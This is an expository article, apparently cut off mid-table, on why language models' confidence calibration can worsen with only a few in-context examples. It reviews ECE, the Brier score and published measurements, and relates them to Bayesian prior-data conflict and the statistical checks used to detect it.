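# Why a language model's confidence can become less reliable when it is given only a few examples

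## Examples in a prompt, confidence and Bayesian updating

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. In-context learning adapts the model to a task without changing its weights, the numbers fixed in training. The user writes a few solved examples into the prompt, adds an unsolved case, and takes the model's prediction of what comes next as the answer. Each solved example is called a "shot", so a prompt with no examples is zero-shot and a prompt with only a few is low-shot. The practice spread with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and is appealing because setting up a new task takes only a few lines of typing.

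Adding examples to a prompt usually makes a language model's answers more accurate. But *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that the model's probabilities often become less trustworthy over the first few examples before they improve. In the paper, "low-shot" means fewer than four examples. One candidate explanation is what Bayesian statisticians call prior-data conflict, a clash between earlier beliefs and new data. To judge this explanation, a reader needs to know how people score a model's confidence and how a Bayesian revises a belief after a few observations.

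### Reading a confidence from a prompt

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives a short example prompt for sorting film reviews by sentiment. The first two lines are "Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative" and "Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive". The prompt ends with "Input: Amazing. Sentiment:", leaving the last label blank.

Given this text, the model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-3, not just the two labels. The experimenter looks up the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative". Suppose they are 0.54 and 0.06. The other 0.40 goes to words like "Great", which are sensible continuations but not labels. Dividing both probabilities by their sum, 0.60, gives 0.90 and 0.10, so the predicted label is Positive and the confidence is 0.90.

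Two experimenters can report quite different confidences for the same model on the same prompt if only one of them does that division. Without it, the same output yields a confidence of 0.54. Zhang and colleagues list an average zero-shot confidence of 0.214 for LLaMA-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, on a news task with four topics. The largest of four probabilities that add up to one can't be below 0.25, so some of the probability must have gone to words other than the labels and been left out of that figure.

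Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish confidence measured by token probabilities from confidence put into words ("I am 80% sure") and confidence shown in behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can do well on one and badly on another. Zhang and colleagues use token probabilities, and "confidence" here means the probability the model assigns to the chosen label.

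### Scoring the confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, one expects 80 to be correct. In symbols, with $\hat Y$ the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence,

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

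An overconfident model is right less often than its confidence implies, and an underconfident one more often. This is a property of a whole pile of answers, and a single answer can't have it or lack it. (A warning about the literature: Zhao and colleagues use "calibration" for a different operation, in which they rescale the label probabilities until a contentless input such as "N/A" gets even scores. They note the difference themselves.)

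No finite test set has many answers at a confidence of exactly 0.80, so the usual measure groups answers into bins. Let bin $B_m$ hold $|B_m|$ of the $N$ answers, with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here are ten invented answers to a two-label task, in two bins.

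| Bin | Confidences of right answers | Confidences of wrong answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.82, 0.90, 0.90, 0.98 | 0.86, 0.94 | 0.90 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.23 |

The lower bin is underconfident and the upper bin overconfident. The ECE is $0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.6 \times 0.233 = 0.20$.

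If all ten answers go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.78, the accuracy is 0.70, and the ECE falls to 0.08, because the errors of the two original bins partly cancel. The ECE is never smaller than the gap between overall confidence and overall accuracy, but it can be a good deal larger, depending on the bins. It is also noisy in small samples. If one of the two wrong answers in the upper bin had been right, the two-bin ECE would have dropped from 0.20 to 0.10.

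A model with a low ECE can still be bad at its task. If a test set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a model that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 every time will be right half the time. Its ECE is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy, but it can't tell positive reviews from negative ones. Real models come fairly close to this. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences with two labels, Zhang and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of 48.3% and an ECE of only 0.038 for the smaller LLaMA-7B. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model with any level of accuracy can push its ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

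The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is harder to fool. With $\hat p_i$ the confidence of answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\hat p_i - y_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. To see what it rewards, suppose that answers of some kind are right with probability $p$ and the model gives them confidence $q$. The expected score is

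$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero only when $q = p$. The term $p(1-p)$ remains even when the confidence is exactly right. It is largest at $p = 0.5$, and a model can reduce it only by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones or by getting more of them right. The coin-flipping model has no miscalibration penalty, but its answers are useless, and its second term is 0.25, the maximum.

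The ten answers in the table score 0.252, slightly worse than if the model had given every answer a confidence of 0.50, even though it got seven of the ten right. Nearly two thirds of that score comes from the two mistakes made at confidences of 0.86 and 0.94. The model would have scored 0.21 if it had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.70.

### Updating a belief about one number

Bayesian inference begins with a prior, a probability distribution over an unknown quantity before any data are seen. The likelihood is the probability of the data given each possible value of that quantity. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result to sum to one gives the posterior, the distribution after the data are seen. The predictive distribution gives probabilities for the next observation, averaged over the posterior.

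Breheny's *The normal distribution*, a lecture for a biostatistics course, illustrates this by estimating the concentration of trihalomethanes, a suspected carcinogen, in one supply of tap water. The prior comes from records of other supplies, which average 120 micrograms per litre with a standard deviation of 10. The assay's measurement error has a standard deviation of 5, and its two readings are 128 and 132.

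In general form, call the unknown $\theta$. The prior is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and each of $n$ observations is normal around $\theta$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Their average is $\bar y$. The product of prior and likelihood is the exponential of a quadratic in $\theta$, so the posterior is normal too. Anderson (2019), in *Inference for a Mean of a Normal Distributed Variable*, goes through the algebra, which comes down to completing the square:

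$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{m/\tau^2 + n\bar y/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2 + n/\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{posterior variance} = \frac{1}{1/\tau^2 + n/\sigma^2}.$$

The inverse of a variance is a precision, and the denominators show that precisions simply add, one contribution from the prior and one from each observation. Multiplying top and bottom by $\sigma^2$, and writing $\kappa = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, makes the formulas easier to read:

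$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{\kappa m + n\bar y}{\kappa + n}, \qquad \text{posterior variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\kappa + n}.$$

The prior acts exactly like $\kappa$ extra observations with average $m$. Statisticians therefore call $\kappa$ the prior sample size, though it need not be a whole number.

For the tap water, $\kappa = 25/100 = 1/4$, so the prior from other supplies counts for a quarter of one reading. The posterior mean is $(0.25 \times 120 + 2 \times 130)/2.25 = 128.9$, and the posterior variance is $25/2.25 = 11.1$, a standard deviation of 3.3. The prior barely moves the estimate from the readings' average of 130. If other supplies had varied far less, with a standard deviation of 2.5, $\kappa$ would be 4, the prior would outweigh the two readings by two to one, and the posterior mean would be 123.3.

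A prediction of the third reading is uncertain because of both the assay's error and the remaining doubt about $\theta$. Their variances add to give $25 + 11.1 = 36.1$, a standard deviation of 6.0. We can express this prediction as a probability, like the confidence we read from a language model. For example, the probability that the next reading will be above 120 is 0.50 before any data and 0.93 after the two readings.

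The 0.93 is calibrated if water supplies really do scatter around 120 with a standard deviation of 10 and the assay errs as described. Across many supplies, 93% of the predictions made with that confidence would then come true. Predictions made after one reading, or none, would also be calibrated. Having little data makes a Bayesian less sure, but the Bayesian becomes miscalibrated only if something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the arithmetic.

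Oddly, the variance formula does not contain $\bar y$. Two readings that averaged 180, six prior standard deviations from 120, would leave a posterior exactly as narrow as two that averaged 130. Statisticians use the term "prior-data conflict" when data are this surprising under the prior.

### A hidden task in place of a hidden number

The bridge to language models is a proposal by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*: in-context learning acts like inference about a hidden task. In pretraining, the long first phase of training on ordinary text, each document has some underlying "concept" that holds it together. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. A model can predict such text well only if it picks up from the earlier sentences which concept is at work. Pretraining thus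 supplies a prior over concepts, and the examples in a prompt play the part of the data. When a prompt consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was", the two examples are evidence for the task of matching names to nationalities, and GPT-3 puts its largest probability on "Polish". Xie and colleagues write the model's output as a predictive distribution,

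$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}),$$

which has the same structure as the prediction of a third reading: work out the forecast under each possible value of the unknown, then average, with the posterior as weights. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes the process as "locating" a concept that the model already has.

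A toy version with only two concepts shows how quickly a few examples can change a prediction. Suppose that in the pretraining text an occupation follows a name four times as often as a nationality does, so the prior is 0.8 for the occupation task and 0.2 for the nationality task. Suppose also that each nationality example is ten times as probable under the nationality task, and that "Polish" has a probability of 0.9 under that task and almost zero under the other. The probability of "Polish" is then 0.18 with no examples, 0.64 with one and 0.87 with two. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of the nationality task by ten, whereas in the tap-water model each new reading shifts the estimate less than a reading of the same value would have done earlier.

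The proof in Xie and colleagues relies on the same multiplication. After $n$ examples, the weight on a wrong concept relative to the right one behaves like $\exp(n\, r_n)$, where $r_n$ is the average log-ratio of the examples' probability under the wrong concept to their probability under the right one. If the examples distinguish the concepts clearly enough, $r_n$ converges to a negative value and the wrong concept's relative weight goes to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem concerns the model's most probable answer in the limit of many examples.

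*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes this view as a prominent theory of in-context learning, in which the hidden variable may be as loose as a writing style or as exact as the coefficients of a linear regression.

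## What measurements show from zero to eight examples

The claim that calibration gets worse before it gets better comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues. They tested Meta's LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on prompts with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 8 solved examples. They repeated each measurement ten times and used ten confidence bins. Some of the tasks were simple classification, such as sorting news stories by topic (AGNews) or film-review sentences by sentiment (SST-2). Others required more reasoning, such as answering multiple-choice questions about everyday life (Commonsense QA) or yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out (Strategy QA).

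With the largest model, the first example raised the ECE in six of the eight tasks. The ECE had returned to its zero-shot level by eight examples in only one of those six.

| Course of the ECE, LLaMA-30B | Number of tasks | Which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Falls with the first example | 2 | AGNews, Strategy QA |
| Rises with the first example, back at the zero-shot level by eight | 1 | SST-2 |
| Rises with the first example, still above the zero-shot level at eight | 5 | Commonsense QA and four others |

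On SST-2 the ECE was 0.083 with no examples, 0.163 with one and 0.080 with eight. On Commonsense QA it went from 0.048 to about 0.29 and stayed there. The paper's abstract describes models that become more miscalibrated at first "before achieving better calibration". That isn't necessarily wrong, since ECE can fall from a peak and still end above its starting point, but readers could easily assume that all eight curves look like the one for SST-2.

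Even that curve is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists different ECEs for SST-2 and two other tasks. In that table, SST-2 starts at 0.106, jumps to 0.339 with one example and ends at 0.287, so it does not recover. In a third table, the 30-billion-parameter row for OpenBook QA repeats the row for Commonsense QA, presumably because of a copying error. The jump at the first example appears in both versions of the SST-2 numbers, so it probably isn't a typing error, but no single value in these tables is strong evidence.

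The explanation for the rise in ECE depends on whether it lasts. If ECE falls again, a few more examples correct whatever problem the first one caused. If ECE is still high at eight examples, either correcting the problem takes more than eight or the zero-shot ECE was never a good baseline.

The zero-shot figures do look like a poor benchmark. Many of the low ones go with poor accuracy, as with LLaMA-7B on SST-2, and the ECE of a coin-flipping model can hardly do anything but rise. Suppose that one example turns such a model, on a two-label task, into one that is right 80% of the time and always 95% confident. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.15. Its Brier score meanwhile falls from 0.25 to

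$$0.15^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.18.$$

The new probabilities are much more useful than the old ones, even though their ECE is higher. Even if this model were completely certain of every answer, its Brier score would be 0.20, which is still better than the earlier 0.25. So a rise in ECE at the first example doesn't by itself show that the example did harm.

### Too little confidence on reviews, too much on reasoning

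ECE adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy without regard to their direction, so an ECE of 0.163 might mean that the model was overconfident or underconfident. For SST-2, the accuracy mostly shows which it was.

Split the ECE into the part $O$ that comes from overconfident bins and the part $U$ that comes from underconfident ones, so that $\mathrm{ECE} = O + U$. Confidence can't exceed 1. The gap in an overconfident bin is therefore at most $1 - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, the share of wrong answers in that bin. Adding up over the bins gives

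$$O \le 1 - \text{accuracy}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U \ge \mathrm{ECE} - (1 - \text{accuracy}).$$

With one example, LLaMA-30B got 93.0% of the SST-2 sentences right. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.070 of the 0.163, which leaves at least 0.093 for underconfidence. This bound holds in each of the ten repetitions, so it also holds for their averages. Average confidence minus accuracy equals $O - U$, which is at most $0.070 - 0.093 = -0.023$. The model's average confidence was therefore at most 0.907, which was too low for the accuracy it had reached.

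Some of this underconfidence may come from the model assigning probability to words other than the labels, as it did on AGNews with no examples. If it assigned a tenth of its probability to those other words, the measured confidence would be a tenth lower than the rescaled confidence. This may also help explain why the ECE on AGNews fell, since an example that shows what an answer looks like could shift that probability back to the labels.

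Zhang and colleagues' reliability plots, which graph accuracy against confidence, show that the models were overconfident on the reasoning tasks. If the whole ECE of 0.29 on Commonsense QA is overconfidence, the model's average confidence was 29 percentage points above its accuracy. A user who trusted every low-shot answer a bit less would do better on Commonsense QA but worse on SST-2. An explanation of the pattern also has to account for both overconfidence and underconfidence.

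The kind of model matters too. Zhang and colleagues tested Mistral and several tuned models, which had further training after pretraining. On SST-2, the ECE rose with the first example in the base models, which are trained only to predict text, but not in the tuned ones. This makes the result harder to apply to chatbots, which are tuned models.

### An earlier study that found improvement

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had already reported the apparent opposite, that calibration was typically good without examples and better with five. They tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models. Calibration also improved with model size in almost all cases.

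The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the multiple-choice comparison in Kadavath and colleagues covers only zero and five examples and could not have detected a temporary rise in calibration error between them. LLaMA-30B's ECE on SST-2 was 0.083 with zero examples and 0.080 with eight, so a test of only those two points would have shown a slight improvement. This doesn't explain the Commonsense QA result, where comparing the endpoints would have shown a sharp deterioration, so there must be other differences.

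One of them is probably the format of the questions. Kadavath and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, each with a letter, and read off the probabilities of the letters. The model therefore had every option available before choosing, and each option corresponded to a single token. Without the list, a model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and neither number is a fair measure of its confidence. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse, and the largest model seemed biased against choosing that option. Giving it 20 examples didn't improve its performance. If a clear list of options already does part of what the first example does for a bare prompt, adding that example should disturb the model's calibration less.

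Pooling tasks may also matter. Kadavath and colleagues plotted the trend for BIG-Bench as a whole, while Zhang and colleagues reported each task separately. Suppose a model answers two tasks of equal size with a confidence of 0.80, and is right 93% of the time on one and 67% on the other. Each task has an ECE of 0.13, but the pooled accuracy is 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero. With fixed bins, the pooled ECE can never be higher than the average of the separate ones, and it is lower whenever an underconfident task shares a bin with an overconfident one. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) reports that language models can look well calibrated on average but be significantly miscalibrated in finer-grained settings. LLaMA's calibration errors on SST-2 and the reasoning tasks went in opposite directions, so a pooled score would probably have looked better than the individual ones.

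Nobody has shown how much each of these differences contributes to the disagreement. The models also differed in their training, and Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each of their ten bins, which can change an ECE by itself. They found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the separate BIG-Bench tasks, so their results don't suggest that good calibration simply follows from high accuracy.

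Examples clearly helped with a different sort of confidence. The model first proposed an answer, then judged whether that answer was true or false, and the probability it gave to "true" served as its confidence. Without examples, this confidence was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50% whatever the answer. Giving the model up to 20 examples improved calibration more than it improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. So whether calibration gets better or worse depends partly on which probability the experimenter measures.

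### Small datasets and newer models

The problem may come from having little data, whether the data are used in a prompt or for training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, compared these two uses on small subsets of seven datasets. Their main model was Flan-T5-large, a Google model already instruction-tuned on many tasks. They tested it without examples, with examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. They also fine-tuned a version on prompts that contained examples.

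| ECE of Flan-T5-large | Zero-shot | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI (does one text follow from another?) | 0.356 | 0.351 | 0.316 | 0.280 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five grades) | 0.142 | 0.183 | 0.403 | 0.360 |
| NLU++ (what does a user want?) | 0.231 | 0.129 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Manifestos (political texts) | 0.432 | 0.476 | 0.201 | 0.214 |
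| Hate speech | 0.318 | 0.271 | 0.354 | 0.193 |

The table leaves out SST-2 and RTE, both two-label tasks, because their published ECEs can't be right. For SST-2, Li and colleagues report a zero-shot accuracy of 94.67% and an ECE of 0.907. With two labels, the confidence in the chosen label lies between 0.5 and 1, so a right answer can add at most 0.5 to the total gap and a wrong one at most 1. The ECE therefore can't exceed $0.947 \times 0.5 + 0.053 = 0.53$. With examples in the prompt, they report a negative log-likelihood of 0.135 for SST-2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.87 for the true label. That is too high for a model with an ECE of 0.915, the figure they list beside it. Whatever caused these errors could also have affected the other tasks, so the rest of the numbers deserve some caution.

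For what these measurements are worth, adding examples to the prompt clearly lowered the ECE on NLU++ and hate speech, raised it somewhat on SST-5 and Manifestos, and left it about the same on ANLI. Fine-tuning had larger effects in both directions, nearly eliminating the ECE on NLU++ and almost tripling it on SST-5. So, at least in this model, poor calibration with little data also occurs with fine-tuning, and an explanation that covers only prompting may be too narrow.

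Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, measured the ECE of newer models before applying their own method for correcting confidence. Their eight test tasks range from detecting toxic comments to answering medical exam questions. Their prompts told the model what the labels were, and they rescaled the probabilities of the permitted labels to sum to one, so that none went to other words. They used a "smooth" ECE, which replaces the bins with a weighted average over answers of similar confidence.

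| Average ECE before correction | Randomly chosen examples | Examples similar to the test question |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 0.257 | 0.183 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (Google) | 0.209 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 0.102 | 0.083 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash (Google) | 0.122 | 0.102 |

The Gemini figures cover only four of the tasks, with five, six or eight examples in the prompt. Even so, the models clearly differ. On Commonsense QA with random examples, the ECE was 0.218 for Phi-4-mini and 0.066 for Qwen3.5-9B. LLaMA-30B's high figure on this dataset may be due as much to the model itself as to learning from a few examples.

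Adding examples made little difference to the average ECE. Across the three smaller models, Dhar and colleagues report an average of 0.190 for prompts with 3 to 10 examples and 0.181 for prompts with 5 to 15. The ranges overlap, which hides some of the change, but a separate plot for Phi-4-mini also shows only a mild improvement. Accuracy typically rose with more examples. For Phi-4-mini, choosing similar examples instead of random ones lowered the average ECE by 0.074, so the choice of examples seems to matter quite a lot.

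Some datasets don't follow the average pattern. On When2Call, which tests whether a model can decide when to use an external tool, ECE rose with more examples while accuracy stayed about the same. On the toxic-comment dataset Wikitoxic, ECE fluctuated at the highest numbers of examples. Dhar and colleagues say calibration error behaves "erratically", and they cite Zhang and colleagues as evidence that it follows no predictable pattern as examples are added. This reading is rather different from one in which the error rises and then recovers.

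Their worst case was Phi-4-mini on Wildguard, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts with 15 labels. With random examples, the model was right only 26.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.465. The bound from SST-2 has a counterpart for underconfidence, which can't contribute more to the ECE than the accuracy because confidence can't be below zero. At least $0.465 - 0.264 = 0.201$ of the ECE must therefore come from overconfidence. With similar examples, accuracy rose to 55.2% and the ECE fell to 0.249.

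### What a falling ECE can hide

A model's ECE may improve while its confidence remains of little use for spotting mistakes. *Calibrate to Discriminate* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested five chat models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on five classification tasks, with zero, three and ten examples. The models gave right and wrong answers about the same confidence, both with no examples and with ten. In some cases, the less confident answers were more accurate.

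The ECE can miss this completely, as it does with the coin-flipping model. Cheng and colleagues used a measure called MacroCE to catch such cases. It averages $1 - \hat p$ over the right answers and $\hat p$ over the wrong ones, where $\hat p$ is the model's confidence, and then averages the two results. A model with the same confidence $c$ in every answer scores $\tfrac12\bigl((1-c) + c\bigr) = 0.5$, whatever $c$ is. A model whose confidence is 0.9 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong scores 0.25. Chat models given few examples scored poorly enough that the researchers proposed a new prompting method to lower their scores.

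Accuracy doesn't always improve steadily with more examples either. In the same experiments, the smallest Llama 2 model's F1 score, a measure of how well it sorts items into classes, rose from 0.37 with no examples to 0.54 with three, then fell to 0.46 with ten. The largest Llama 3 model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.78 to 0.80 over the same steps.

With no examples, the accuracy of stated confidence varies so much between models that they seem unlikely to follow a common curve as examples are added. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to state, before answering, how likely they were to get a question right. They scored each model by the average squared difference between its stated probabilities and the share of correct answers in 100 attempts, so lower is better. On TriviaQA, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.120, much better than the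 0.264 expected from random numbers. Olmo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 0.272, barely better than its random baseline of 0.275.

With no solved examples in the prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B gave confidence ratings that were less accurate than random numbers on the harder factual questions of SimpleQA. It got about 3% of the questions right, and its ratings scored 0.467, against 0.311 for random numbers (lower is better). The square root of 0.467 is 0.68, so its stated chances of being right were typically off by roughly 68 percentage points. A model this overconfident at the start has far more room to improve than to get worse, while the reverse is true of a base model with evenly spread probabilities.

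### How general the rise is

Later measurements mostly leave out the range where calibration error should rise. Kadavath and colleagues compared zero examples with five on multiple-choice questions, Cheng and colleagues compared zero with three, and the lowest range for which Dhar and colleagues give an average starts at three. The evidence for a jump at the first example therefore comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found it in most of their tasks with LLaMA-30B, but not in the tuned models on SST-2. Only one of eight tasks clearly shows the error rising and then recovering, and there is a conflicting set of numbers for that task. More evidence supports the weaker claim that adding a few examples improves accuracy more reliably than it improves calibration.

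## How statisticians detect and handle a conflict between prior and data

To judge whether prior-data conflict explains the jump in calibration error at the first example, we need to know what counts as a conflict. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, use the term for cases where some values of the unknown quantity would explain the data well, but the prior gives those values almost no probability. They distinguish this from another way a Bayesian analysis can fail, in which the data are surprising whatever value the quantity has, so the likelihood is probably wrong.

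In the tap-water example, the prior has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10, and the assay's error has a standard deviation of 5. Two readings of 178 and 182 agree with each other and fit a concentration of 180 very well, but they conflict with the prior because 180 is six prior standard deviations from 120. Readings of 80 and 180 would instead show that somebody has misjudged the assay. Their average, 130, fits the prior, but such an accurate assay should almost never give readings 100 apart for the same water, whatever its concentration.

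More readings will eventually outweigh a bad prior, but they won't correct a wrong likelihood. Evans and Moshonov therefore recommend checking the likelihood first and looking for a conflict between prior and data only if the likelihood passes. A single reading isn't enough to check the likelihood here, because any one reading fits some concentration perfectly. A reading of 180, for example, could come from unusual water or from a broken assay.

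In Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning, a prior-data conflict would mean that the examples come from a task the model has learned but to which it assigns a low prior probability. If the examples fit no task the model has learned, the likelihood is wrong instead. One example is often not enough to distinguish these cases.

### A posterior that suits neither side

Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single observation with noise variance 1 comes out at 6. The prior sample size $\kappa$ is 1, so the prior and the observation get equal weight, and the posterior mean is 3, halfway between 0 and 6. The posterior is normal with variance 0.5, which gives a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.4. The result is high confidence in a range that contains neither the prior mean nor the observation.

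The posterior would have been just as narrow if the observation had been 0, equal to the prior mean, because the posterior variance doesn't depend on how far the observation is from that mean.

The posterior $N(3, 0.5)$ is calculated correctly, but it assumes that the prior is certainly right. If the unknown values do come from $N(0, 1)$, an observation at least 6 away from zero turns up about once in 45,000 tries, and on those occasions the true value is close to 3. But hardly anyone is so sure of a prior that they would find such a rare observation more believable than a mistake in the prior.

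A conflict also makes the answer depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody thought about much. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 moves the estimate from 0.50 to 0.69 if the observation was 1, but from 3.0 to 4.2 if it was 6. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, proved a general version of this for inferences that rank values by how much the data raise belief in them. These inferences are effectively robust to the choice of prior when there is no conflict, but may not be when there is one.

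### The check, step by step

Evans and Moshonov first reduce the data to a minimal sufficient statistic, the most compact summary that keeps everything the likelihood depends on. For a normal mean with known noise, this is the average, and for a series of yes-or-no observations, it is the number of yeses. They prove that once this summary is fixed, the distribution of the remaining details doesn't depend on the prior, so those details can help test the likelihood but can't reveal a conflict between the prior and the data.

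The next step is to work out the summary's prior predictive distribution, which is the distribution it would have if the prior were right. An average of $n$ observations is the true value plus an error with variance $\sigma^2/n$, so its prior predictive distribution is $N(m,\ \tau^2 + \sigma^2/n)$. In the example this is $N(0, 2)$.

Finally, they compute the probability, under that distribution, of a summary at least as improbable as the one observed. For the normal mean,

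$$z = \frac{|\bar y - m|}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}}, \qquad p = 2\bigl(1 - \Phi(z)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Here $z = 6/\sqrt{2} = 4.24$ and $p$ is about 0.00002.

Noise can put an observation further from the prior mean than the true value is. Evans and Moshonov's version allows for this, so an observation has to lie somewhat further out before it counts as surprising. Skipping the middle step and comparing the observation directly with the prior would ignore this noise and give a $z$ of 6.

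They also give a yes-or-no example, in which the prior for an unknown proportion is a beta distribution with a mean of 0.2 that counts for as much as 25 earlier observations. They simulated ten observations with a true proportion of 0.9 and got nine yeses, for which $p$ is 0.000117. Another ten, simulated with a true proportion of 0.25, gave one yes and a $p$ of 0.74.

If the prior is uniform, so that every proportion is equally likely, $p$ is always 1 for a fixed number of yes-or-no observations. No result can then conflict with the prior, and Evans and Moshonov require this of any prior called noninformative. A drawback of the check is that $p$ depends on when the experimenter planned to stop collecting data. If a coin gives one head in 20 tosses and the plan was to toss it 20 times, $p$ is 1 under the uniform prior. If the plan was to keep tossing until the first head, $p$ is 0.05, although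 the posterior is the same. The values differ because $p$ is a tail probability, which depends on results that could have occurred but didn't, and the two plans make different results possible.

So a small $p$ is a reason to re-examine the prior, but it does not prove a conflict. *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, a guide by statisticians at the drug company Novartis, describes prior-data conflict as shorthand for a continuum of "tension" that nobody can clearly diagnose.

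### Two refinements

Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, look at how far the data have moved the belief. Writing $g(\theta)$ for the prior and $g(\theta \mid y)$ for the posterior, one of their measures is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(y) = \int g(\theta \mid y)\, \log\frac{g(\theta \mid y)}{g(\theta)}\, d\theta .$$

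They then compute how often data generated from the prior would move the belief at least as much. In the example, the divergence is 4.60, compared with an average of 0.35 for data generated from the prior. The divergence always increases with the distance between the observation and the prior mean, so $p$ is again 0.00002. Nott and colleagues show that the two checks always agree for a normal mean with known noise.

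The advantage of the divergence check is that its result doesn't depend on how the summary is expressed. Evans and Moshonov's $p$ can change if the analyst records the exponential of the average instead of the average, even though both carry the same information. But one version of the divergence check gives a $p$ of 0.049 for 40 heads in 40 tosses under a uniform prior, even though a uniform prior shouldn't be able to conflict with any data. Nott and colleagues admit that this seems strange.

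Chakraborty, Nott and Evans (2022), in *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference*, adapted the divergence check to models that can generate data but have no computable likelihood. They draw many parameter values from the prior, simulate data from each, and fit a mixture of normal distributions to the results. The mixture gives an approximate posterior for any dataset, so the thousands of divergences that the check needs take little computation.

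A small $p$ from either check leaves open what is wrong with the prior. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, place the prior in a larger family, with an extra parameter $\gamma$ that equals $\gamma_0$ for the original prior. Their statistic is the rate at which the data's log-probability rises as the prior changes:

$$S(y) = \frac{d}{d\gamma}\log p(y \mid \gamma)\Big|_{\gamma = \gamma_0}.$$

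If $\gamma$ is the variance of the normal prior, $S$ is 4.25 in the example, whereas it averages zero for data generated from the prior. Widening the prior would therefore make the observation much more probable. Expanding the prior through its variance gives the same $p$ as before, but a different expansion might change the shape of the prior's tails. The researchers used an expansion of that kind to test the prior behind the lasso, a popular method for shrinking regression coefficients. Their check compared well with an existing test, but did worse in regressions with more coefficients than observations.

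### How little a few observations reveal

Detecting a conflict is much harder with a few noisy observations than with a single precise one. Suppose the true value is a distance $\delta$ from the prior mean. The average of the observations will then typically be about $\delta$ away too. Since $\sigma^2 = \kappa\tau^2$, the standard deviation in the check's denominator is $\tau\sqrt{1 + \kappa/n}$, and the expected score is

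$$z = \frac{\delta/\tau}{\sqrt{1 + \kappa/n}}.$$

Take a true value three prior standard deviations from the prior mean, and a prior that counts for four observations.

| Observations | Expected $z$ | $p$ at that $z$ | Chance that $p$ falls below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 0.18 | 24% |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.08 | 39% |
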